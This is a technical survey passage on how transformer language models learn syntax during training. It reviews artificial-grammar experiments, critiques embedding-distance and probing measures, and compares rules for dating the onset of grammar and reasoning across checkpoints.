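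Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the models largely mimic dynamic programming, but accept that it is nearly impossible to identify which version a model uses, since the same table can be filled in a huge number of ways. They also trained a model whose attention depended only on distance, so it couldn't target phrase ends, which fall in different places in different strings. Probes still recovered its hidden symbols just as well, and its predictions were better than the original GPT-2's, though worse than the best variant's. Attending to phrase ends therefore probably helps, but a model can represent the structure without it. Each model was trained only once, so the results don't show how much chance matters.

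Zhao and colleagues proved that a transformer can run the Inside-Outside algorithm, which fills in a similar table with probabilities instead of ones and zeros. They also proved that this algorithm gives the lowest possible loss when a model has to restore masked words in text from a probabilistic context-free grammar. Their exact construction for a grammar of English needs about 1,600 attention heads in each layer, while BERT has 12. An approximate version with 15 heads still scored above 70% on a standard measure of parsing accuracy.

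Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, built a transformer by hand that puts almost no probability on words that a bounded-depth grammar forbids. The number of layers it needs grows in proportion to the depth of the grammar, and the number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of possible tree shapes and to the square of the number of rules. Each hidden symbol has its own direction in the residual stream, which would explain why a linear probe can find it.

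The result covers only grammars without recursion, so phrases of the same kind can't nest to unlimited depth. It also assumes that all the rules for a given symbol have the same length, which isn't true of Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars or of the small one above. A hand-built transformer proves only that suitable weights exist. Gradient descent may never produce them, or may produce others that work differently.

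### Short-range structure comes first

Researchers can also use artificial grammars to see in what order a model learns a grammar's levels. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) generated strings of 16 symbols from a tree in which every symbol splits into two, four times over. They also made versions of the data by cutting the tree at a chosen height. Symbols at that height then depend on the root but no longer on one another, and everything below the cut stays the same. As a result, symbols in the string are closely related only within blocks of two, four or eight, depending on the cut. For each version, belief propagation gives the exact probability of any missing symbol.

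They trained a four-layer transformer to fill in missing symbols in the uncut strings, and compared its predictions throughout training with the exact answers for each version. Early on, the predictions were closest to the answers for the most heavily cut data. The predictions then moved towards the answers for larger and larger blocks, and finally matched those for the full tree. Accuracy rose in steps over roughly a thousand passes through the data.

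In another experiment, the transformer had to identify the root symbol. Early in training, its accuracy rose on both cut and uncut strings. Later, accuracy fell on the most heavily cut strings because the model had begun to rely on long-range relations that those strings lack. This is better evidence than a probe could give, because it shows that the model uses those relations.

Allen-Zhu and Li saw the same order in their much larger models, though less sharply. After 2,500 training steps, probes on the better model identified the symbols just above the letters with 100% accuracy. Their accuracy on the symbols just below the root was 71%, hardly higher than for a model with random weights, but it rose to 93% by step 100,000.

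This order has at least two possible explanations. A model may need the lower levels before it can learn the higher ones, or long-range relations may be weaker and take more training to detect. Garnier-Brun and colleagues say their result is consistent with the second explanation, but their experiments don't rule out the first. The same ambiguity affects any claim that reasoning depends on grammar because models learn grammar first.

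### Data that fit two rules

In these experiments only one grammar generated the data. In the experiments on question formation, however, the training examples fit both a word-order rule and a hierarchical one. McCoy and colleagues added their second task, on verb endings, to make sure that a preference for the hierarchical rule wasn't peculiar to questions. Putting "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense gives "swims" under the hierarchical rule and "swim" under the word-order rule. In training, the two nouns were either both singular or both plural, so both rules gave the same verb form.

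A network that follows the word-order rule might be unable to learn the other rule, or might just prefer the one it chose. McCoy and colleagues tested this by training new networks on examples that fit only one of the two rules. Ordinary recurrent networks learned whichever rule the examples supported and got the first word of the question right every time, so the difference was one of preference rather than ability.

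The typical tree-based network moved the correct auxiliary 99% of the time when given correct trees, but only 5% of the time when given trees that branched to the right for every sentence. Marking the phrases with brackets in the text raised an ordinary network's accuracy to only 35%.

Ahuja and colleagues kept the tasks but changed what the network had to predict. One training example has 21 tokens, containing a statement, a task marker and the matching question. Ordinary language modelling computes the loss on all of them, while a close variant computes it only on the question's ten tokens. On English questions, language modelling averaged about 75% accuracy over five runs, some of which reached 100%. The variant averaged 60% at best, even after a search over many model sizes. Models trained to classify or fill in blanks did worse. Recurrent networks also learned the hierarchical rule when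 they had to predict every token, so the earlier ones may have failed partly because they had to predict only the output.

Why should predicting the statement help with the question? Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical grammar is the simplest account of the whole text, even if moving the first auxiliary is the simpler rule for questions alone. They tested this on a smaller task, in which a model only has to make verbs agree. They wrote one grammar in which the verb agrees with its subject and another in which it agrees with the latest noun, and scored each by

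p(grammar | data) ∝ p(data | grammar) · p(grammar)

The last term is smaller for grammars with more symbols and rules. They added two extreme grammars for comparison, and applied all four to a training set with 120 sentence patterns and another with 12. The scores are logarithms, so values closer to zero are better:

| Grammar | Simplicity (120 patterns) | Fit (120 patterns) | Total (120 patterns) | Total (12 patterns) |
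|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Word order | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of memorised patterns | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any word after any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence patterns, the hierarchical grammar is clearly the better description of the data, because it needs only 38 rules, compared with 63 for the word-order grammar, and fits almost as well. Transformers trained on these patterns made nearly every main verb agree with its subject. Transformers trained on 12 patterns got about half of these verbs right, which means they had no preference between the hierarchical rule and the word-order rule.

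That evidence is suggestive, but it comes from two training sets and one task, and Ahuja and colleagues call the link a correlation. The smaller set also fits the theory less well than the larger one. The hierarchical grammar still scores higher than the word-order grammar there, so comparing only those two would have predicted a hierarchical preference that the transformers didn't show. The theory fits the smaller set only because the loosest of the four grammars scores highest.

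### Late generalisation and unstable runs

Models often learn the hierarchical rule long after they have stopped making mistakes on familiar kinds of sentence. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, named this structural grokking, after a similar delay in networks that learn arithmetic. Earlier researchers had stopped training once accuracy on familiar sentences levelled off. At that point, Murty and colleagues' transformers averaged under 40% on questions that separate the two rules and under 50% on verbs. By the end of 300,000 steps, the averages had risen to a little under 90% and 80%. Among models with 2 to 10 layers, those of intermediate depth learned the hierarchical rule most often.

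Murty and colleagues attribute the failures in earlier studies to early stopping and badly chosen model depths. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ahuja and colleagues trained for just as long with other objectives, and their models still mostly failed.

Murty and colleagues also measured how closely a tree could approximate each model's internal computation. The best-fitting trees became close to the correct syntax in all the models, including those that never adopted the hierarchical rule. Finding the right structure inside a model therefore didn't show that the model would apply it to new sentences. Tree-likeness was a better indicator of generalisation, since it was highest at the depth that generalised best.

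Ahuja and colleagues found both the hierarchical rule and the word-order rule inside the same model. They took a transformer after 15,000 training steps, when it scored 30% on questions where the two rules give different answers, and searched for attention heads to switch off. The model scored 100% with one set of heads left on and 0% with another, which is the score the word-order rule would give. The search used some of the test questions, so it might have created these abilities, but the same procedure failed on networks with random weights. They could find the word-order heads from about step 6,000 and the hierarchical ones from about step 9,000, when the full model still scored only 5%. Both sets were still there at the end of training. When they added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find any heads that followed the word-order rule.

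Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced the competition to the training data. The question examples in these experiments fit both rules, but the models also practise copying statements, some of which have a clause inside the subject, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". When Qin and colleagues removed all such statements, none of 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When all the statements for copying were of this kind, most runs learned it.

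This fits well with what Ahuja and colleagues found about training objectives. To predict "does" after "sing", a model has to use the fact that "walrus" is singular. It only needs to learn this if it is trained to predict the statement itself, because when it writes out the copy, it can take "does" from the original.

Mixing the two kinds of statement made training unstable. In many runs, accuracy on the questions that separate the rules swung between high and low, while loss and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed steady. Qin and colleagues measured the swings by averaging the change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. In this experiment, the runs that settled ended near either 100% or 0% accuracy on the questions that separate the rules, so an average such as 75% may be close to the score of hardly any individual model.

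The number of different tree structures among the copied statements also mattered. With fewer than 5, models handled the structures they had seen but couldn't extend the rule to others. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, models reliably learned the hierarchical rule. Finding out when a model learns a rule would take several runs and frequent checkpoints, since in an unstable run the model can seem to learn it more than once.

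None of these experiments can test whether grammar and reasoning develop together, because a network that knows only 72 words, or three letters, can't attempt the word problems in a reasoning benchmark. Researchers have used artificial languages to prepare models for ordinary text, and abstract sequence tasks to look for attention heads that handle symbols in models already trained on ordinary text. But to follow both grammar and reasoning, they need a model that has learned from ordinary text, which means losing the advantage of a grammar whose structure they know.

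## Measuring structure inside a model

Researchers who study models trained on ordinary text have no known grammar to check against, so they rely on indirect measures. Some compare the vectors a model produces for related sentences, some train a probe to predict a sentence's structure from the vectors, and others score only the model's choices between sentences. All of these measures can rise for reasons that have little to do with grammar.

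### Embedding distance

Michelle Chen et al. rest much of their case on embedding distance. They use Pythia-410M, a small model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. For a sentence s of n tokens, they take the last layer's vectors, h₁ to hₙ, and average them:

h̄(s) = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n

They do the same for the transformed sentence A(s), subtract one average from the other, and take the length of the result:

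Δ(s) = h̄(A(s)) − h̄(s)

d(s, A(s)) = ‖Δ(s)‖

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Michelle Chen et al. use d to measure structural understanding, and interpret its growth during training as increasing sensitivity to syntax.

But d responds to any difference between the two sentences, and extra words are enough to produce one. Suppose a transformation adds two tokens, with vectors a and b, and leaves every other vector exactly as it was. If the original average was m, the average moves by

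(a + b − 2m) / (n + 2)

A model that treated a passive sentence as the same collection of words as the active, plus "was" and "by", would still produce a distance above zero, and short sentences would tend to produce larger distances. In a real model, the vectors for the other words also change, because attention brings in information from earlier words, but the added words still contribute to the distance.

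The choice of the last layer is also questionable, because that layer feeds the next-token prediction and its vectors largely reflect which words are likely to come next. Graichen and colleagues looked at 56 studies that used probes to compare layers and found that syntax was most often easiest to read from the middle layers.

A more basic problem with embedding distance is that it depends on the length of the vectors. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) are 1.41 apart. Doubling both gives (6, 8) and (8, 6), which are 2.83 apart. Cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the vectors, is 0.96 for both pairs.

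This matters because transformers like Pythia rescale each vector to a standard size before a layer processes it, and again before converting the final vector into probabilities. If training doubled every vector that leaves the last layer, d would double but the model's predictions would barely change. The paper describes its vectors as residual-stream activations, which normally means they are taken before the final rescaling. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) explain in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that a layer's computation depends far more on a vector's direction than on its size.

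Vectors can grow or shrink during training. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) reports that the outputs of attention and MLP blocks kept growing late in training at every model width it tested, and attributes this to a drift that the rescaling makes harmless. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) found that the weights of the T5 model grew with the square root of the number of steps, fastest in the later layers. McClendon and colleagues continued some training runs from a point where activations were near their largest. The typical activation then shrank by 11% to 18% with weight decay, a common setting that pulls weights towards zero at each step, but kept growing without it. These results don't show whether the vectors in Pythia-410M's last layer grew or shrank, but recording their average length at each checkpoint would.

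A few extreme values can also distort the average. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, found that the largest activation in Pythia-1.4B ended up about 2,350 times the median. Such activations usually occur at the first token or at punctuation, and hardly vary with the input. If the first token has a value of 350 in one coordinate, it adds 70 to the average of a five-token sentence and 50 to that of a seven-token one, so d includes a gap of 20 that comes only from sentence length. The distortion is smaller in the last layers than in the middle ones, where the extreme values are largest. It also changes during training, since in the late layers the ratio of largest to median activation rose for about 60,000 steps and then declined.

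### Correcting the distance

The simplest correction is to divide each average by its own length before subtracting. The example vectors become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart before and after doubling.

That removes the effect of overall size, but a few coordinates can still dominate the result. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, removed one of the 768 coordinates from the vectors in BERT's second-to-last layer. Cosine similarities computed without it explained less than 5% of the variation in the originals. Euclidean distance, which Michelle Chen et al. use, had much the same weakness. The dominant coordinates had no comparable influence on the models' predictions, and they tracked a word's position and punctuation, both of which change when a statement becomes a question.

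Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each coordinate by subtracting its average over a large sample of text and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardising each checkpoint separately also removes differences in the overall size of the vectors, because doubling all the vectors doubles the averages and standard deviations too.

Directions can also change for reasons unrelated to syntax. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) report that the last-layer vectors of Pythia models with up to 160 million weights abruptly became more alike late in training, around the time their predictions got worse. This doesn't seem to have happened in Pythia-410M. In *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply the final layer turns the vectors it receives, compared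 with the layer before it. Their measure for Pythia-1B was 1.03 a fifth of the way through training, 2.79 at two fifths and 11.2 at the end. This doesn't prove that d is inflated, because the distances between vectors would stay the same if the final layer turned them all in the same way, but it is a good reason to measure several layers.

None of these corrections deals with the added words. For that, researchers can compare each transformation with an edit C that changes about as many words but leaves the structure alone:

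ratio = average d(s, A(s)) / average d(s, C(s))

If s is "The teacher thanked the student", C(s) could be "The teacher expressed gratitude to the student". Suppose the average embedding distance is 1.2 for the passives and 1.0 for the control edits at one checkpoint, and 2.4 and 2.0 at a later one. Both distances have doubled, but their ratio is still 1.2, so the increase is not specific to passives. If the ratio did rise, a second control containing "was" and "by" would help rule out an effect of those two words.

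### Difference vectors and clusters

The length of Δ(s) doesn't capture its direction. If passives always moved the average in about the same direction, whatever the sentence was about, the model might be treating the passive as a single operation. Michelle Chen et al. looked for such patterns by grouping the difference vectors with K-means, which places k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Chen et al. set k to 10 to match their ten labels.

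They used two methods to reduce the vectors to two dimensions for plotting. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. The other method, t-SNE, keeps close neighbours close, but the gaps it leaves between groups can be misleading.

In the t-SNE plots, the ten transformations overlapped at the start of training and formed well-separated groups between steps 16,000 and 64,000 of 143,000. Related transformations were often close together, which Michelle Chen et al. take as a sign that the model organises grammatical knowledge hierarchically. They mention separability scores but give no values in the text, so readers have to judge the separation by eye. The k-means result adds little evidence of separation, because k-means returns ten groups from any data when k is 10.

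Shared words could produce the same clusters. In the simple case above, where the other vectors stay fixed, the difference vector of every passive includes the term (a + b) / (n + 2), where a and b are the vectors for "was" and "by" and are the same in every passive. Most of the other transformations also add or remove particular words or punctuation marks, so a program that only counted these could sort most of the pairs correctly.

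The overlap at step 0 suggests that having the same words isn't enough when the vectors are random. But training gives common words like "was" and "by" distinctive vectors whether or not the model learns how a passive relates to its active counterpart.

The positions of the clusters are also hard to interpret. Swapping the sentences in a pair reverses the sign of Δ(s), so the two raising variants that are inverses of each other should point in opposite directions even if the model represents them identically. The two passive variants with the same pattern should overlap for any model.

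This test would be much more informative with matched edits that add "was" and "by" without making the sentence passive. If the change from "The teacher thanked the student" to "The student was waiting by the teacher" clustered with the passives, the cluster would mostly reflect those two words. Researchers could also try passives without them, such as "The student got thanked". A direction that the model uses for passives in general should extend to these sentences.

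In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) describe a way to reduce the influence of individual words. They averaged DeepSeek-V3's vectors over sentences with the same syntactic structure, and separately over sentences with the same meaning. Subtracting either average from a sentence's vector strongly affected its similarity to other sentences with the corresponding structure or meaning. Syntactic and semantic information also varied differently across the layers. Averaging over many sentences should cancel out most content words, though it would keep any function words they all share.

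### Probes and control tasks

For their probes, Michelle Chen et al. used linear discriminant analysis, which finds one direction that separates two groups:

v = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the average vector for one transformation, μ₂ is the average for all the others, and S describes how vectors spread out within the groups. Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot within the groups. They applied this to the last token's vector in every layer of Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, and reported near-perfect separation.

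Some of this is easy to detect from the last token, because a question ends in a question mark. The prompts in the paper's fine-tuning experiments also label each transformation with a letter, as in "Transform (A)", and the paper doesn't specify whether the text used for the probes included that label. If it did, the probes could have succeeded by detecting the letter.

Recovering a whole dependency tree is harder. The best-known method, the structural probe, looks for a matrix B such that

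‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j in the tree

In "The teacher thanked the student", the verb links to "teacher" and "student", and each noun links to its own "the". "Teacher" and "student" are two links apart, and the two instances of "the" are four apart. After predicting all the distances, a program connects the words into the tree with the smallest total distance and counts how many of the true links that tree contains. If the tree misses one of the four true links, the score is 75%.

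A probe can do well without finding any syntax in the vectors if it can identify each word and memorise that word's usual label from its own training data. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. For dependency links, they randomly chose whether each word would always attach to itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A probe can solve these control tasks only by memorising. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

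They tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent model from 2018:

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Dependency links | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency links | Small neural network | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The neural network probe was barely more accurate than the linear probe at predicting real part-of-speech tags, but much more accurate at predicting random ones. It also learned random dependency links slightly better than real ones, so its 92.3% accuracy on real links is poor evidence that ELMo represents dependency trees.

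Probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes could identify words more easily from the first layer. Similarly, if training makes words easier to identify from one checkpoint to the next, probe accuracy may rise even though the model has learned no more syntax.

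Control tasks aren't perfect either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other tests suggested that this probe was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task is due to the probe alone. If a model's vectors keep words clearly apart, any probe can memorise more easily. It therefore makes sense to also run each probe on a model with random weights, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with their artificial grammars.

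### Probe scores against BLiMP

If probes measure grammatical knowledge that a model uses, models with better probe scores should do better on grammar tests. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this using BLiMP and 32 models of up to 8 billion weights. Twenty-one of the models predict the next token, including Pythia-410M and several versions of GPT-2 and Llama. The others were seven encoder models like BERT and four sizes of T5.

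They trained three syntax probes for each model on about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English. The first two were the structural probe and a variant that rotates and stretches the vectors. The third, the head word probe, predicts which word each word depends on. To reduce the influence of word identity, they subtracted each word's input vector from its vectors in later layers. They used the layer with the best score, which for most models was in the first half of the network.

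Better models might have better vectors in general, which would raise both probe scores and BLiMP accuracy without any direct connection between the two. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe that has nothing to do with sentence structure. It takes two words with the same part of speech and predicts how far apart they are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context. They fitted regressions of this form, with one data point for each model:

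BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · syntax score + β₂ · control score + error

They also fitted versions with only one of the probes. These are the results for BLiMP as a whole, where adjusted R² is roughly the share of the differences in BLiMP accuracy that the probe accounts for (it can fall slightly below zero):

| Probe used alone | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
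| Rotated and stretched variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, in the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, in the head word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

The best syntax probe accounted for about 5% of the differences between models, and models with a tree score ten points higher scored only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP on average. Only the control probe, which does not measure syntax, gave a statistically significant result.

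Splitting BLiMP into 13 phenomena helped little. The structural probe and its variant predicted accuracy on anaphor agreement (choosing "themselves" over "herself" after "many girls", for example) with an adjusted R² of 0.27 and 0.36, respectively. But the control probe did about as well on irregular word forms, at 0.30, so one such success may be a coincidence. On subject-verb agreement, where a tree should help most, the structural probe's adjusted R² was 0.007.

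Agarwal and colleagues also examined individual links between words. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", for example, a model needs to connect "aggravate" with "prints" to avoid "aggravates". They checked whether the structural probe found the crucial link in each sentence and whether the model chose the grammatical sentence over its ungrammatical counterpart. In three of the four difficult test sets they chose, the two outcomes disagreed in roughly 40% to 60% of cases for most models, compared with the 50% expected from two unrelated coin flips.

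This is a strong reason not to substitute probe scores for grammar tests, but it doesn't prove that the two are unrelated. With 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak one. BLiMP is also an imperfect standard, since simple rules about word position solve most of it. The regressions compare different models, so a probe might still track grammar well across the checkpoints of a single model. Sample size is less of a concern for the single-link results, which rest on more than 200 sentence pairs in each set.

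The wider literature shows a similar mismatch. Graichen and colleagues found that 85% of 147 probing studies reported recovering syntactic information, and that this rate did not differ substantially between phenomena. Behavioural tests do show clear differences, with models generally handling agreement better than negation or restrictions on which arguments a verb can take. Journals' preference for positive results may have raised the 85%, but a method that succeeds almost everywhere reveals little about which parts of grammar a model has mastered.

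### Which measures to combine

Accuracy on minimal pairs should be the main measure of whether a model has learned a piece of grammar. It measures what the model does, doesn't depend on the size of the vectors, and needs no probe that could learn the task by itself. A model can still score well by using shortcuts, so the pairs need the controls that BLiMP often lacks. Accuracy also can't show whether a model connects a passive with its active counterpart, so vectors are still worth measuring.

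The best measure for tracking how abstract syntax emerges during training is probably a standardised distance divided by the distance for matched edits, calculated in several layers and at every checkpoint. A linear probe can also show where in the model the structure is easiest to read, if researchers report the probe's selectivity and its score on random weights. Raw embedding distance adds very little to these two measures.

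Researchers should then change the vectors at a few checkpoints to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues combined several of these steps in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025). For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they found the 1% of units, or single coordinates of the residual stream, whose values differed most between good and bad sentences. They ranked units by a t-statistic, which divides a difference by its uncertainty and so doesn't depend on a unit's scale. When they selected units separately from two halves of the same set, the overlap was 63% to 95%. When they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half as bad, the overlap was about 1%. Switching off the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units.

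McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a specific hypothesis about how vectors store structure. A plain sum of word vectors is the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". They instead approximated a model's vector for a sentence by

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is a vector for a word, rᵢ is a vector for its role, such as subject or object, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. W and b then convert the sum into the model's own format. "Cats" now contributes something different as a subject than as an object.

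When McCoy, Soulos and colleagues replaced the real vectors with these approximations, the models behaved much as before. The researchers could also edit a model's internal representation of a sentence. After they moved "clever" to a different role in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The approximation even worked for "scientist" as a subject when they had fitted it only on sentences with "scientist" in other roles. Such generalization across roles is close to what linguists mean by abstract structure.

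Pythia-12B, one of the seven language models they analysed, has public checkpoints, so researchers could repeat the test throughout its training. If embedding distance rose while edits like these had no new effect and accuracy on minimal pairs stayed flat, the rise would probably be unrelated to grammar.

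## Dating when grammar and reasoning appear

Testing every checkpoint of a model on grammar and reasoning gives a researcher two curves that show how each score changed during training. To say which ability came first, the researcher has to reduce each curve to a single date, its onset. There are several ways to do this, and they can give dates for the same curve that differ by a factor of eight or more.

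### Rules for an onset

The simplest way to date when an ability appears is to find the first checkpoint whose score reaches a threshold. The threshold can be fixed, such as 70% correct, or relative, such as 97% of the model's best score at any checkpoint.

Angelica Chen et al. (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, look for the point of sharpest acceleration instead. If f(t) is the score at time t and Δ is a fixed interval, the onset is the t that maximises

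[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

which is the gain in the interval after t minus the gain in the interval before it.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier fit an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid to the whole series of scores:

y = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + exp(−β(x − x₀)))

Here x is the logarithm of the number of training tokens, y_min and y_max are the curve's lower and upper limits, and β sets its steepness. The onset is x₀, where the curve is halfway between those limits.

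Take an invented grammar test on which guessing scores 50%:

| Tokens (billions) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 51 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

The rules give four different onsets:

| Rule | Calculation | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpest acceleration | gain of 4 points in the doubling before, 10 in the doubling after | 4 billion |
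| Sigmoid midpoint | halfway between 50% and 80% is 65% | 8 billion |
| Fixed threshold | first score of at least 70% | 16 billion |
| Relative threshold | first score of at least 77.6%, which is 97% of 80% | 32 billion |

All of these rules are valid, but they date different stages of the improvement. The sharpest acceleration shows when the score starts rising quickly, the midpoint shows when half the improvement is over, and a high relative threshold shows when nearly all of it is. Comparing dates from different rules can therefore mislead researchers. If grammar and reasoning both followed exactly this curve, someone who dated grammar by the 70% threshold and reasoning by the sharpest acceleration would conclude that reasoning came first, after a quarter as much training.

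Relative thresholds also give misleading results when a model never learns the task. If its score on a four-choice test stays between 25% and 27%, the first checkpoint already reaches 90% of the best score, so the rule assigns an early onset to an ability the model never acquires.

Accuracy can make an onset look more sudden than it is. Suppose the log probability of the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair, minus that of the ungrammatical one, is −3, −2, −1 and 1 at four successive checkpoints. The model improves from each checkpoint to the next, but its accuracy on the pair is 0, 0, 0 and 1.

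### Checkpoint spacing and log axes

Even an exact rule can only pick one of the available checkpoints or interpolate between them. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier used ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, from 1 billion tokens to 3.9 trillion, each trained on about two and a half times as many tokens as the one before. They date grammar to about 10 billion tokens, which falls between the checkpoints at 5 and 13 billion. They estimated that date from the shape of the curve, and the true midpoint could be anywhere between those two checkpoints.

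Spacing checkpoints logarithmically makes sense for abilities that appear early. On a graph 20 centimetres wide with a linear axis running to 3.9 trillion tokens, the 10 billion mark is half a millimetre from the left edge. On a logarithmic axis that starts at 1 billion, it is 5.6 centimetres from the edge.

But a logarithmic axis can also make steady growth look like a late jump. A score that rises by one point for every 100 billion tokens will have gained a tenth of a point by 10 billion tokens, one point by 100 billion and 39 points by 3.9 trillion. On a logarithmic axis, this curve looks almost flat for half the width of the graph and then rises steeply. A sigmoid fitted to it would still have a midpoint, even though the score rose no faster there than at any other time. The midpoint would also depend on the fitted ceiling, which is a guess if the score is still rising at the last checkpoint.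 This is a bigger problem for reasoning than for grammar, because reasoning scores are often still rising when training ends.

The onset given by the acceleration rule depends on the axis. The invented curve gains 1 point per billion tokens between 1 and 2 billion, 2 points per billion between 2 and 4 billion, and 2.5 points per billion between 4 and 8 billion. Its slope per billion tokens therefore increases most at 2 billion, which puts the onset there instead of at 4 billion, where it falls when slope is measured per doubling.

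### When grammar appears

The older evidence comes mostly from masked models such as BERT, which learn by filling in blanks in text. Chang and Bergen concluded that these models learn syntactic rules within roughly the first 20% of training.

In *Probing Across Time*, one of the studies behind that figure, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, for a million steps and tested 62 checkpoints. Probes for parts of speech, phrases and dependencies made 97% of their overall improvement within the first 200,000 steps. On BLiMP, the model learned agreement and irregular verb forms at least as quickly, but some other phenomena took longer. On most tests of facts and common sense, it needed more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) also found that syntactic probes on RoBERTa peaked early, while probes for named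 entities and for who did what to whom kept improving.

Reasoning is hard to place on the same timeline because RoBERTa learned hardly any. When Liu, Wang and colleagues tested it on comparing the sizes of objects, it did no better than guessing. Another task was to choose between words like "never" and "always" in sentences such as "A chicken [blank] has horns". RoBERTa scored highest on this task before any training, so a relative threshold would date the ability to step 0.

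Angelica Chen et al. found a much more abrupt change in BERT. In all three of their runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. As the drop began, some attention heads started to specialise in linking words to their grammatical neighbours, a pattern the researchers call syntactic attention structure. They measured it by reading a dependency tree off the attention weights and counting the correct links. This count jumped shortly before accuracy on BLiMP did. Both jumps remained when they used continuous measures instead of accuracy, and when they plotted the scores against the size of the model's weights instead of training steps, so neither seems to be an artefact of the scoring or the axis. They argue that the grammatical behaviour depends on the attention structure, and they tested this by suppressing that structure during training.

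None of this shows whether the early grammar is abstract. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) tested whether GPT-2 small learns about whole classes of verbs at once or about one verb at a time. They had 450 checkpoints covering 400,000 training steps, far more than most studies. Some of their verbs, such as "give" and "sell", take a recipient after "to", while others, such as "go" and "walk", take a destination. A model should therefore predict words like "public" or "family" after "gave it to the", and words like "airport" or "scene" after "goes to the".

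For each verb, Jian and Manning averaged the model's next-token probabilities over many real sentences. They compared the averages for two verbs, A and B, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(A, B) = ½ KL(A ‖ M) + ½ KL(B ‖ M), with M = (A + B) / 2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model learned verb by verb, "give" and "sell" should become different early and more similar later. If it learned classes first, "give" should become different from "go" while still matching "sell".

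The difference between recipient verbs and destination verbs emerged about 50 steps before any differences within either class. For two other classes, verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", differences between and within the classes emerged together. Differences between classes peaked by step 3,000 at the latest, whereas differences within classes kept increasing until the end of training. To see what learning verb by verb would look like, the researchers wrote a program that only counted which words occur near each verb. In that program's results, recipient verbs diverged from one another first and became more alike as the counts grew.

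A lead of 50 steps is small, and it comes from comparing a statistical test for verb classes with an average for individual verbs. These two measures may not be equally sensitive. The firmer result is that verb-specific differences never appeared first in any of the constructions tested.

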